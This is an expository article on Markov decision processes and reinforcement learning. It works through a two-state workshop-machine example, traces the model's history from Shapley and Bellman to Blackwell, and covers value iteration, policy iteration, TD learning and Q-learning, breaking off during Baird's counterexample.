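# Markov decision processes, the policy objective in deep reinforcement learning, and why neural-network policies are hard to interpret

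## The five parts of a Markov decision process and what a policy is

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions whose outcomes depend partly on the choice and partly on chance. Economists, ecologists, operations researchers and robotics engineers use MDPs. They also underlie reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Such a network can choose very well even when nobody, including its makers, can explain how it chooses.

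### States, actions, transitions and rewards

A workshop machine provides an example small enough to solve by hand. The machine is either Good or Worn. When it is Good, the workshop can only run it, which earns 10; afterwards the machine is still Good with probability 0.8 and Worn with probability 0.2. When it is Worn, the workshop can either run it, which earns 4 and leaves it Worn, or repair it, which costs 5 and makes it Good again. The same rules apply at every step, and the process never ends.

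The agent makes the choices, and the environment is everything the agent interacts with. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), counts anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. By this rule, a robot's motors are usually part of the environment, even though they are inside the robot. The reward calculation is also part of the environment, because it defines the task.

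A state (s) is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. An action (a) is one of the options available in that state. The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ given the present state and action; the vertical bar means "given". For any state and action, these probabilities add up to 1. The reward R(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking an action in a state, and a penalty is a negative reward. The discount factor (γ, gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

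| Part | Symbol | In the machine example |
|---|---|---|
| States | S | Good, Worn |
| Actions | A | Run in Good; Run or Repair in Worn |
| Transition function | P | Run in Good: Good 0.8, Worn 0.2. Run in Worn: Worn 1. Repair in Worn: Good 1 |
| Reward | R | Run in Good: 10. Run in Worn: 4. Repair in Worn: −5 |
| Discount factor | γ | 0.9 to begin with |

Some texts let the reward also depend on the next state and write R(s, a, s′). The difference is mostly notational. Murphy (2024), in an overview also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, shows that averaging R(s, a, s′) over the possible next states gives R(s, a). If running the machine in Good gave a reward of 11 when it did not wear out and 6 when it did, the average would be 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 6 = 10, and every expected total below would stay the same.

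### When the state leaves something out

The word "Markov" refers to a condition on the states. Given the present state and action, the past tells nothing more about the next state and reward. For the next state, with t numbering the steps, this reads:

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀)

The machine has this Markov property by construction. A Good machine wears out on its next run with probability 0.2, whether it has just been repaired or has been running for fifty steps. Real machines probably don't behave this way. If the chance of wear rises with every run since the last repair, the labels Good and Worn are no longer enough, because knowing the machine's record would help predict its next condition. Adding the number of runs since repair to the state, as in "Good, seven runs since repair", restores the property. Sutton and Barto therefore treat the Markov property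 as a restriction on the state, which must include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future.

A moving ball is a clearer example of a state without the Markov property. Suppose a ball travels one cell per step along a row of cells, and the state records only its position. If the ball is now in cell 5, it will move to cell 6 if it came from cell 4, and to cell 4 if it came from cell 6. The next state depends on the previous position as well as the current one, so the Markov property does not hold. Adding the ball's speed and direction to the state ("cell 5, one cell per step to the right") restores the property. Leaving them out also makes it harder to choose good actions, because a rule based only on position must give the same action whether the ball is approaching or moving away.

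This problem arises in video games. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out that a Pong player may need to know whether the ball is moving towards the paddle or away from it, which the latest screen does not show. The usual remedy is to give the program the last four screens. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) reports that changing how many screens the program receives or skips greatly affects the scores of DQN, a well-known game-playing network. He concludes that a single screen is only an observation, and that these games are better described as partially observable MDPs, in which the agent does not see the state itself. The complete history of screens and actions would always satisfy the Markov property, but it grows with every step, and in practice nobody uses it.

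### Return, policy and value

The return is the sum of the discounted rewards along one run of the process. With r₀ for the reward at the start, r₁ for the one after it, and so on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the machine starts Good, stays Good through one run, wears out on the next, goes in for repair and then runs again. The rewards are 10, 10, −5 and 10, and at γ = 0.9 these four steps contribute 10 + 9 − 4.05 + 7.29 = 22.24 to the return. Discounting keeps the total finite even though the process never stops, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. Other tasks, such as a game of chess, do end. Sutton and Barto apply the same formula to these tasks by treating the end as a state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward, and in this case γ may equal 1.

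A policy (π) is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, written π(s) = a. A stochastic policy gives a probability for each action in each state, written π(a | s). In the machine example, the agent has a choice only when the machine is Worn, so there are two deterministic policies, "never repair" and "always repair when Worn". There are also infinitely many stochastic policies, such as tossing a coin each time to decide whether to repair. But a problem with 100 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, a 31-digit number.

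Since chance affects the return, policies have to be compared by their expected return, the average over all the ways a run could go. The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state when the agent follows a given policy π:

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s ]

E stands for the expected value, and Σ for the sum over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy only afterwards. It therefore puts a number on departing from the policy once:

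Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

The objective of reinforcement learning can now be stated in one line. Find the policy π that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where the average runs over the starting state, the random transitions and any randomness in the policy itself. One might expect the best policy to depend on where the process starts. With finitely many states and actions it need not. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, restate the classical result that at least one deterministic policy attains the highest possible value in every state at once. This is an optimal policy. The starting state begins to matter when the search covers only some policies, for example those that a network of a certain size can represent, because then no candidate need be the best everywhere.

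### Solving the machine

The value of a state equals the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This relation is the Bellman equation, and for two states it can be solved with school algebra (for larger models a computer approaches the solution by repeated calculation). Take γ = 0.9 and the policy of never repairing. A Worn machine then earns 4 forever:

V(Worn) = 4 + 0.9 V(Worn), so V(Worn) = 4 / 0.1 = 40

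V(Good) = 10 + 0.9 [0.8 V(Good) + 0.2 × 40] = 17.2 + 0.72 V(Good), so V(Good) = 17.2 / 0.28 ≈ 61.4

Under the policy of repairing whenever the machine is Worn, each value depends on the other:

V(Worn) = −5 + 0.9 V(Good)

V(Good) = 10 + 0.72 V(Good) + 0.18 V(Worn)

Substituting the upper equation into the lower one gives V(Good) = 9.1 / 0.118 ≈ 77.1, and from this V(Worn) ≈ 64.4. Repairing is better from both states and is the optimal policy. Tossing a coin when the machine is Worn gives values in between, about 74.1 from Good and 59.7 from Worn.

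Action values give the same answer without a full calculation for the new policy. Suppose the workshop's policy is never to repair, but it makes a single exception in the Worn state. Then Q(Worn, Repair) = −5 + 0.9 × 61.4 ≈ 50.3, compared with 40 for running on. Repairing once has the higher value, which is a sign that the policy can be improved.

### What the discount factor decides

All of this assumed γ = 0.9. To see how much depends on that number, compare the two states under the policy of never repairing and call the difference in their values D. A Good machine earns 6 more than a Worn one on the present run, and keeps its advantage with probability 0.8, so D = 6 + 0.8γD, or D = 6 / (1 − 0.8γ). A repair costs 9 relative to running the Worn machine (5 paid out and 4 forgone) and brings the advantage D one step later. It is worthwhile if

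6γ / (1 − 0.8γ) > 9

which works out as γ > 9 / 13.2, or about 0.68. Below that figure the workshop does better never to repair.

| γ | Never repair: from Good / from Worn | Repair when Worn: from Good / from Worn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0 / 8.0 | 17.3 / 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 61.4 / 40.0 | 77.1 / 64.4 |
| 0.99 | 428.8 / 400.0 | 752.1 / 739.6 |

Every row has the same machine wear, earnings and repair bill. Only γ, the weight on the future, differs, and changing it reverses the decision. An exercise in Sutton and Barto has the same structure. One action gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the step back to the starting state, while the other gives 0 immediately and 2 on the step back. The first action is better when γ is below 0.5, and the second is better when γ is above 0.5.

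The optimal policy can change with γ in other MDPs too. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the result that, in a finite MDP, the range of γ from 0 up to 1 divides into a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal policy. The machine has two segments, which meet at 0.68. Above the last border, the optimal policy stays the same however close γ comes to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) calls this border the Blackwell discount factor and proves that every finite MDP has one. A policy that is optimal above it also earns the highest long-run average reward per step. In the machine example, a Good machine lasts five runs on average and then needs one repair, for a total reward of 45 over six steps, or 7.5 per step, compared with 4 per step for a machine left Worn.

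Authors differ on whether γ belongs in the definition of an MDP. Chi and colleagues include it, which gives the five parts used here. Other texts list four parts and introduce γ only with the objective. Castro also lists five, but his fifth is a probability distribution over starting states. He assigns γ to the agent because, when two discount factors lead to different policies, nothing in the environment determines which policy is better. He also points out that researchers train game-playing programs with γ below 1 but report their undiscounted scores, which is a different objective from the one used in training. The machine example seems a good argument for including γ, because without it we can't say whether the workshop should repair the machine. Under either convention, a claim that a policy is optimal is incomplete without the discount factor.

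The discount factor γ can be read as a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. A reward of 1 at every step, discounted and summed forever, equals exactly 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Murphy notes that discounting is also equivalent to assuming that the process ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, so that it lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. At the machine's threshold, the horizon is only about three steps, too short to recover the cost of a repair.

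The horizon is a rough measure, and rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.99, about 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond step 100. The paper *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead defines the horizon as the number of steps that contain half of the total weight, which is 69 steps at γ = 0.99. Both measures count steps rather than seconds, so the right γ depends on how often the agent acts. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the choice as often problem-dependent, with values close to 1 in common use. A robot that acts every tenth of a second at γ = 0.95 has a horizon of about two seconds. If its engineers double the rate at which it acts, they have to raise γ to about 0.975 to keep the same horizon in seconds.

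## How the definition was assembled, 1953 to 1965

Several authors developed the five parts of a Markov decision process over about ten years, in work on games, factory equipment, mail-order sales and statistics. The discount factor was the least settled part. The earliest paper had a substitute for it, and the paper that introduced the word "Markovian" had no discount factor.

### A game that can stop, and a rule that needs only the state

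Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, described a game that two players play over many steps, one winning whatever the other loses. The game has a finite number of positions. At each step both players choose a move simultaneously, and the current position and the two moves determine a payment and the probability of each possible next position. Solan and Vieille (2015), in a retrospective also titled *Stochastic games*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game. It already has the states, actions, transitions and rewards of a Markov decision process, but two players choose the actions.

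Shapley also gave the game a chance of ending at every step. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, restates what follows from this. Let s be the smallest of the stopping probabilities and M the largest payment. The game reaches its second step with probability at most 1 − s, its third with probability at most (1 − s)², and so on, so the expected total cannot exceed

M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M / s

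With payments of up to 10 and a stopping probability of at least 0.1, the expected total is at most 100, although the game has no fixed length. If the stopping probability s is the same in every position, 1 − s acts exactly as a discount factor. Gujar's slides, *Stochastic Games*, list this among the applications of Shapley's result. They also list the case where the second player has only one move in every position, which reduces the game to the "dynamic programming model", in which one person chooses against chance.

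Shapley proved that each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current position. That strategy may have to be random, because an opponent can exploit a predictable player, for example by playing paper against someone who always plays rock. With only one player, there is no opponent to exploit predictable choices, so the strategy doesn't need to be random.

Richard Bellman studied the one-player case. He began *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, an address given in September 1953 and printed the following year, by defining a policy as a sequence of decisions. The classical way to find the best policy was to list every possible sequence, compute the return of each and choose the sequence with the largest return. With ten choices at each of twenty stages, there are 10²⁰ sequences. Bellman argued that this method produces more information than necessary. A rule that gives the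 present decision from the present state is enough to act well now, without knowing the decisions for later stages.

When chance plays a part, the rule is also better than any fixed sequence. A workshop that plans in advance to repair its machine at step 6 will often find that the machine is in good order then, or that it has already run worn for several steps. A rule such as "repair when Worn" adapts to what has happened. In the modern definition, a policy is a rule of this kind.

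Bellman derived his equations from what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first state and first decision are, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that results. Otherwise, replacing them with better decisions would raise the total. A problem with N stages therefore reduces to one decision plus a problem with N − 1 stages.

His gold-mining example has a single digging machine and two mines, Anaconda and Bonanza. In either mine the machine brings up a fixed fraction of the remaining gold with some probability, and otherwise breaks beyond repair. Suppose each mine holds 100 ounces, a dig in Anaconda yields 10 per cent with probability 0.9, and a dig in Bonanza yields 50 per cent with probability 0.5. The expected yields are 9 ounces in Anaconda and 25 in Bonanza. Starting with Anaconda is still better, because digging there and then in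 Bonanza brings 9 + 0.9 × 25 = 31.5 ounces on average, while the reverse order brings 25 + 0.5 × 9 = 29.5. Bellman's solution compares expected gain with expected loss, here by dividing the expected yield by the probability that the machine breaks. That gives 90 for Anaconda and 50 for Bonanza. He added that this rule fails in more complicated problems. The example has no discount factor either, and the risk of breakage takes the place of Shapley's stopping probability.

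### Reward per step, and a mail-order catalogue

Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, turned to a production machine with several possible sources of failure. The state is a list of numbers, one for each source, counting the items produced since someone last examined it. (Counting the runs since the last repair restored the Markov property to the workshop machine in the same way.) At each stage the owner can carry on producing, inspect the machine, or fit new parts. In the notation used here, the best expected total over N steps satisfies

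V_N(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{N−1}(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Nothing in this equation reduces the weight of later rewards, so the total grows without limit as N rises. Bellman proved that it grows steadily. It stays within a fixed distance of N × r, where r is the highest long-run reward per step and does not depend on the starting state. For the workshop machine r is 7.5. Starting Good instead of Worn is worth about 12.5 in a long run, and from either start each further step adds about 7.5.

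The proof assumes that the system can move from any state to any other in a single step, whatever the decision. Bellman noted that weaker conditions would be enough as long as the system does not fall into two separate parts. If it did, the long-run reward could depend on which part the process started in, and there would be no single r.

The model's name dates from these years, though accounts of its origin differ. Bäuerle and Rieder (2010), in *Markov Decision Processes*, trace the term to Bellman in 1954. In his address printed that year, Bellman wrote of "multi-stage decision processes". The title of his 1957 paper is much closer to the modern name.

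Ronald Howard came to the same model through a commercial problem. Howard (2002), in *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes*, recalls a study of catalogue mailing for the retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company. The model had about 50 states, with a transition each season. The reward was the marginal profit from the transition minus the cost of the catalogues mailed. The transition probabilities came from special runs of the company's Addressograph system, a mechanical store of customer addresses. Howard says this system made the approach feasible.

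The best policy differed from the company's existing one. It accepted a lower immediate return where a mailing would move customers into better states later. The model predicted a gain in profitability of a few per cent, or several million dollars a year. A trial on a closely monitored set of customers confirmed the policy, and results from the full customer list later agreed closely with the predictions. This is Howard's own account of confidential work. He thought the data had probably been buried in company archives, so nobody else can easily check the figures.

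He computed the policy on a vacuum-tube computer by value iteration, which improves estimates of the values over many rounds. The slow runs made him suspect there was a more direct way to find the best policy. After about six months of work, he developed policy iteration, which he published in a book in 1960.

### Blackwell's statement and the optimality equation

Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) gives all five parts of the definition in a few sentences: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an immediate income, transition probabilities, and a discount factor β that is at least 0 and less than 1. People use the same definition today, with "reward" in place of "income" and γ in place of β. Blackwell credited Howard's book with the solution for β below 1.

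The highest attainable values, written V∗, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

V∗(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ]

The Bellman equation used earlier to solve the workshop machine gives the values of a policy that someone has already chosen. Here the maximum makes the choice. The same relation for action values is

Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q∗(s′, a′)

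Finding the best action from V∗ requires using the transition probabilities to look one step ahead, whereas with Q∗ it is enough to pick the action with the largest value.

### Why the state is enough

The equation has V∗ on both sides, so the existence and uniqueness of a solution must be proved. Neyman's proof in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* also provides a method for calculating the solution.

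Putting any guess at the values, one number for each state, into the right-hand side of the equation gives a new guess on the left. One such pass through all the states is called a sweep. If two guesses differ by at most D in any state, then for a given state and action, their averages over the next state also differ by at most D. Multiplying the averages by γ reduces this bound to γD, and adding the same reward to both leaves it unchanged. This holds for every action, so the maximums over the actions also differ by at most γD. Each sweep therefore reduces the largest difference between the two guesses to at most γ times its previous size. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction.

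Two different solutions are therefore impossible. A sweep would shrink the gap D between them to at most γD, but it also leaves every solution unchanged, so D must be zero. A solution does exist, because each sweep changes the numbers by at most γ times the previous change. These changes add up to a finite amount, so the numbers converge, and their limit is V∗. Shapley had used the same argument for his games, with 1 − s in place of γ.

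To get a policy from V∗, choose in each state an action that attains the maximum. The result is deterministic and depends only on the state, and its expected return is exactly V∗. It remains to show that nothing more elaborate can do better, such as a strategy that remembers the whole past or tosses coins. Whatever such a strategy does in a state s, the expected reward now plus γ times the expected V∗ of the next state is at most V∗(s), because V∗(s) is the maximum over all actions and an average over actions cannot exceed the maximum. Applying this at every step up to the nth gives

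expected discounted reward over n steps + γⁿ × expected V∗(sₙ) ≤ V∗(s₀)

As n grows, γⁿ shrinks to zero and the second term vanishes. The total return of any strategy is therefore at most V∗(s₀), which the simple policy achieves. Memory cannot help because, by the Markov property, future rewards and transitions do not depend on how the process reached its present state.

A Markov decision process may have several optimal policies. In an example from Bäuerle and Rieder, a player watches someone turn over a shuffled pack of 16 red and 16 black cards and must say "stop" at some point, winning 10 euros if the next card is black and losing 10 if it is red. With two black cards and one red card left, stopping wins 10/3 euros on average. Waiting leads to two black cards (a certain win) with probability 1/3 and to one of each (worth nothing) with probability 2/3, which also averages 10/3 euros. The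 same tie occurs in every state, so all strategies are optimal and the expected gain from the full pack is zero.

The theorem requires the maximum to exist. If a state has infinitely many actions with rewards 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, all leading to the same next state, then for every action there is a better one, and no optimal policy exists. Bellman warned in 1954 that infinite processes raise this difficulty. Bäuerle and Rieder list Blackwell's *Discounted Dynamic Programming* of 1965 among the early mathematically rigorous treatments of the theory.

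### Value iteration and policy iteration on the workshop machine

Value iteration repeats the sweep until the values barely change. Here is how it runs for the workshop machine at γ = 0.9, starting from a guess of zero in both states.

| Sweep | Worn, if Run | Worn, if Repair | New V(Good) | New V(Worn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | −5.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 17.9 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 24.3 | 11.1 |
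| 4 | 14.0 | 16.8 | 29.5 | 16.8 |
| 10 | 36.7 | 39.1 | 51.8 | 39.1 |
| 44 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 76.4 | 63.7 |
| Limit | 62.0 | 64.4 | 77.1 | 64.4 |

Repair becomes the best choice in the third sweep and remains so in every later sweep. When the starting guess is zero, the numbers after N sweeps are also the best returns with exactly N steps left. The workshop should therefore pay for a repair only if it has at least three steps left before it closes. With a deadline, the best policy depends on the time left as well as on the state. When the process never ends, the time left is always the same, so the best policy can depend on the state alone.

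The contraction limits how many sweeps are needed. At γ = 0.9, cutting the error to a hundredth takes at most 44 sweeps, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just below 0.01. At γ = 0.99, it takes at most 459. In the table, the policy is already correct after three sweeps, while V(Worn) is still more than 50 short of its limit. Bellman had made a similar point in 1954, arguing that the policy matters more than the value function, so it may be wiser to approximate the policy directly.

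Policy iteration starts with any policy, solves for its values exactly, and then switches to a better action wherever one exists. If the workshop starts by never repairing, repairing a Worn machine once is worth 50.3, as found earlier, compared with 40 for continuing to run it, so the policy changes to repairing. Running a Worn machine once and then returning to the new policy is worth 4 + 0.9 × 64.4 ≈ 62.0, less than the 64.4 from repairing at once. No switch improves the new policy, so the method stops after one change.

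If switching actions once and then returning to the old policy is an improvement, switching every time is at least as good, because each further switch replaces part of the future with something no worse. The values therefore never fall from one round to the next, and at least one rises unless the policy is already optimal. This means no policy can come up twice, and a finite problem has finitely many policies, so the method must end. When it ends, no action beats the current one in any state, so the values satisfy the optimality equation.

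Bellman's 1954 address describes a related method called "approximation in policy space". He also began with the exact values of a simple policy, but then continued with ordinary sweeps instead of solving for each new policy's values. On the workshop machine, the first sweep raises V(Worn) from 40 to 50.3, while Howard's method goes straight to 64.4. Howard later said that he had not known of Bellman's work, but that his adviser might have known of it and influenced him indirectly.

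### Why it is harder without discounting

Blackwell called the case β = 1 "substantially more difficult". The total reward is then usually infinite, as it is for both of the workshop's policies, so comparing their totals doesn't show which is better. The proof above also fails, because at γ = 1 a sweep might not bring two guesses closer together.

The average reward per step is an obvious replacement, but for some strategies it never converges. Neyman describes a strategy that tosses a fair coin early on, then earns 1 per step in some long blocks and 0 in others, depending on the coin. Each block is so much longer than all the earlier ones together that the running average keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1. The expected reward at each step is 1/2, because exactly one of the two coin results gives a reward of 1 at that step. The strategy is worth 1/2 if we average over the coin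 before looking at the long run, and 0 if we take the lowest level that the running average keeps approaching in each run.

The average is also unaffected by anything that happens only for a limited time. A workshop could run a Worn machine for a thousand steps before starting to repair it, losing about 3,500 in earnings, and its long-run average would still be 7.5.

Blackwell's answer was to treat β = 1 as the limit of cases with β below 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it stays optimal for every γ above the last border, the Blackwell discount factor of the previous section. The proof in the lecture chapter *Blackwell Optimality* shows why a finite problem always has such a policy. The value of a fixed policy solves a set of linear equations, so as γ varies it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. For a Worn machine the two policies of the workshop give

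never repair: 4 / (1 − γ)

always repair: (14γ − 5) / [(1 − γ)(1 + 0.2γ)]

Two such ratios are either equal everywhere or cross only a finite number of times. These two cross once, at the threshold of about 0.68 found earlier. Because there are finitely many policies, there are finitely many crossings, and above the last one the same policy stays best as γ approaches 1. Running a Worn machine for a thousand steps before the first repair is not Blackwell optimal, because the lost earnings are barely discounted when γ is close to 1.

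The same chapter gives the example of a queue in which a single server handles two classes of customer, one more profitable than the other, and cannot interrupt a job. If future rewards are heavily discounted, it can be best to leave the server idle when only less profitable customers are waiting, so that it is free when a more profitable one arrives. As the interest rate approaches zero, the best rule becomes to serve whoever is waiting, taking the more profitable class first, and this rule is Blackwell optimal.

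The undiscounted case took much longer for Shapley's two-player games. Mertens and Neyman (1982) settled it for finite games in *Stochastic games have a value*, almost thirty years after Shapley's paper.

### What the calculation costs

A problem the size of Howard's, with 50 states and only two actions in each, has 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer evaluating a million policies per second would need about 36 years to try them all. A sweep of value iteration takes 50 × 2 × 50 = 5,000 multiplications, one for each combination of state, action and next state, so the 459 sweeps at γ = 0.99 take only about 2.3 million.

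Both methods still keep a table with a row for every state, and the number of states grows quickly as the description becomes more detailed. If Bellman's production machine has six sources of failure and each count runs from 0 to 99, the table has 100⁶, or a trillion, rows. Every sweep has to visit all of them and needs the transition probabilities for each. Bellman's rule based on the current state had stopped the computation from growing with the number of stages, but it still grew with the number of quantities in the state.

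## Learning a policy when the transitions are unknown, 1965 to 2000

Value iteration and policy iteration both need the transition function P and the reward function R. A workshop that has just bought its machine doesn't know that a run wears out a Good machine with probability 0.2, or what a repair costs. It has only its own experience, a list of entries such as "Good, Run, 10, Worn", each giving a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

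The workshop could estimate P and R from this list and then apply the earlier methods. But if the first run wears out the machine, the estimated probability of wear is then 1, and a plan based on this estimate will be poor. From the 1980s onwards, researchers developed methods that learn values, or the policy itself, without estimating P and R.

### Learning from the next prediction

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explained the main idea of temporal-difference (TD) learning with a weather forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Conventional learning waits until Saturday, then corrects all the week's forecasts towards the actual weather. TD learning corrects each forecast towards the next day's forecast. If Monday's forecast was a 50 per cent chance of rain and Tuesday's was 75 per cent, the forecaster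 can raise the prediction for days like Monday as early as Tuesday.

For the value of a state under a given policy, the simplest version of the rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and α is the step size, a number between 0 and 1. The part in square brackets is the TD error, the difference between the new estimate and the old one. When the values are correct, the TD error averages zero in every state, because the Bellman equation then holds.

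Learning from a guess can be more accurate than waiting for the real outcome. Sutton's example is a game in which a player reaches a new position, moves from there to a position known to lose 90 per cent of the time, and then wins by luck. A method that learns from outcomes would rate the new position as winning, while TD learning rates it, more accurately, as bad.

He also tested the idea on a random walk. The walker starts in the middle of a row of seven cells, A to G, and steps left or right with equal probability until it reaches either end. The task is to predict the probability of ending at G, which rises in equal steps from 1/6 at B to 5/6 at F. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared a family of methods called TD(λ), which also correct the predictions for earlier states, with weight λᵏ for the state k steps back. Setting λ = 1 is equivalent to learning from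 outcomes, and setting λ = 0 gives the simple rule above.

When the methods went through each training set repeatedly until their predictions settled, λ = 0 had the smallest error and λ = 1 the largest. With λ = 1, the method learns from outcomes and fits the ten recorded results as closely as possible, including their chance variation, whereas TD(0) gives the predictions implied by the most likely transition probabilities given the data. With only one pass through the data, a λ of about 0.3 was best, because TD(0) passes information back to earlier states too slowly. If the first walk goes D, E, F, G, for example, TD(0) changes only the prediction for F, the last state before the walk ends.

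Sutton also described a case where TD learning can do worse. Suppose a player usually loses from the bad position, but always wins from it after coming from the new position. TD learning would rate the new position too low because the bad position lacks the Markov property.

### Q-learning

TD learning evaluates a policy but doesn't choose one. Christopher Watkins extended it to choosing actions in his 1989 thesis. His method, Q-learning, keeps a table with one number for each state and action. After each experience it changes one entry:

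Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

The right-hand bracket has the same form as the Bellman optimality equation, but it uses one observed reward and next state instead of an average over all possible ones, so it contains no transition probabilities.

Suppose the workshop starts with a table of zeros, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. Its first experience is Good, Run, 10, Worn:

Q(Good, Run) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (10 + 0.9 × 0) = 5

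Its next experience is Worn, Repair, −5, Good:

Q(Worn, Repair) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−5 + 0.9 × 5) = −0.25

The repair cost 5, but its estimated value is already close to zero because it led to a state with an estimated value of 5. The correct figure is 64.4, so the estimate in the table is still far too low.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the optimal action values Q∗ with probability 1 under these conditions:

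- The process is a finite MDP with bounded rewards, and γ is below 1.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.
- The agent stores the values in a table, with a separate entry for each state and action.

Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the third condition. If the sum of the step sizes were finite, learning could stop before the estimates had moved far enough. If the sum of their squares were infinite, as it is with a constant step size of 0.5, random transitions would keep disturbing the estimates. Even with all other values correct, the target for Q(Good, Run) is 79.4 when the machine stays Good and 68.0 when it wears out. A constant step size of 0.5 moves the estimate halfway to one of these targets at each update, so it never settles at their average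 of 77.1.

The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one experience, and the cards are stacked in order, with the starting table at the bottom. To take an action, the player searches down from the top for a card with the current state and chosen action, then tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with probability α, the step size used for that experience. On heads, the player collects the card's reward and continues from its next state, using only the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom receives the starting table's value for that state and action, and the game ends.

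With the workshop's two cards, repairing a Worn machine is worth 0.5 × (−5 + 0.9 × 5) = −0.25 in the card game, which matches the table. Watkins and Dayan showed that the current Q table always contains the optimal action values of the card game. As the stack grows, the game's transition probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real process, so the table approaches Q∗.

The theorem guarantees the result only in the limit. It doesn't say how good the table is after a thousand experiences.

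### Exploration

After its two experiences, the workshop estimates −0.25 for repairing a Worn machine and 0 for running it. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will run the machine the next time it is Worn. This earns 4 and leaves the machine Worn, so the estimate for running rises and the workshop runs it again. The estimate for running approaches 40 while the estimate for repairing stays at −0.25. The workshop never repairs the machine again, although repairing is optimal.

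The agent therefore has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that look worse. A common rule, called ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy), picks a random action with a small probability ε, such as 0.1, and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate. Exploring reduces the reward the agent collects in the meantime, but Watkins and Dayan point out that no method could be sure of finding an optimal policy in a random environment without trying every action infinitely often.

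Q-learning can learn about the optimal policy while following a different one, because its update uses the highest estimated value among the next actions, even if the agent takes another action. Singh and colleagues describe such methods as off-policy, and methods that learn only from the actions taken as on-policy. If the workshop tosses a coin to choose an action whenever the machine is Worn, an on-policy method learns the values of that coin-tossing policy, while Q-learning learns the optimal values from the same experience.

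### TD-Gammon and Baird's counterexample

A table is impractical for large problems because the agent has to update every entry many times. The alternative is a formula with adjustable weights that computes a value from a description of the state. Learning about one state then changes the estimates for similar states, including some the agent has never visited.

The best-known early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s. Its neural network took a board position as input and estimated the chances of winning. The program played against itself, choosing moves that led to positions with high estimates, and used TD learning to adjust the network after each move. It eventually played nearly as well as the best human players. P was known in this case, because the rules of backgammon give the transition probabilities exactly, but the game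 has far too many positions for the sweeps of value iteration. The dice helped with exploration by taking the program into a wide range of positions.

No theorem guaranteed this result. The proof that Q-learning converges requires the values to be stored in a table, and Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gave a simple example in which the weights grow without limit.

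In its usual form, the example has seven states, one in the centre and six around it. Under the policy to be evaluated, every state leads to the centre, and the centre leads to itself. All rewards are zero, so the correct value of every state is zero. The estimates use eight weights, one for each state and one that they share:

V(outer state) = 2 × own weight + shared weight

V(centre) = own weight + 2 × shared weight

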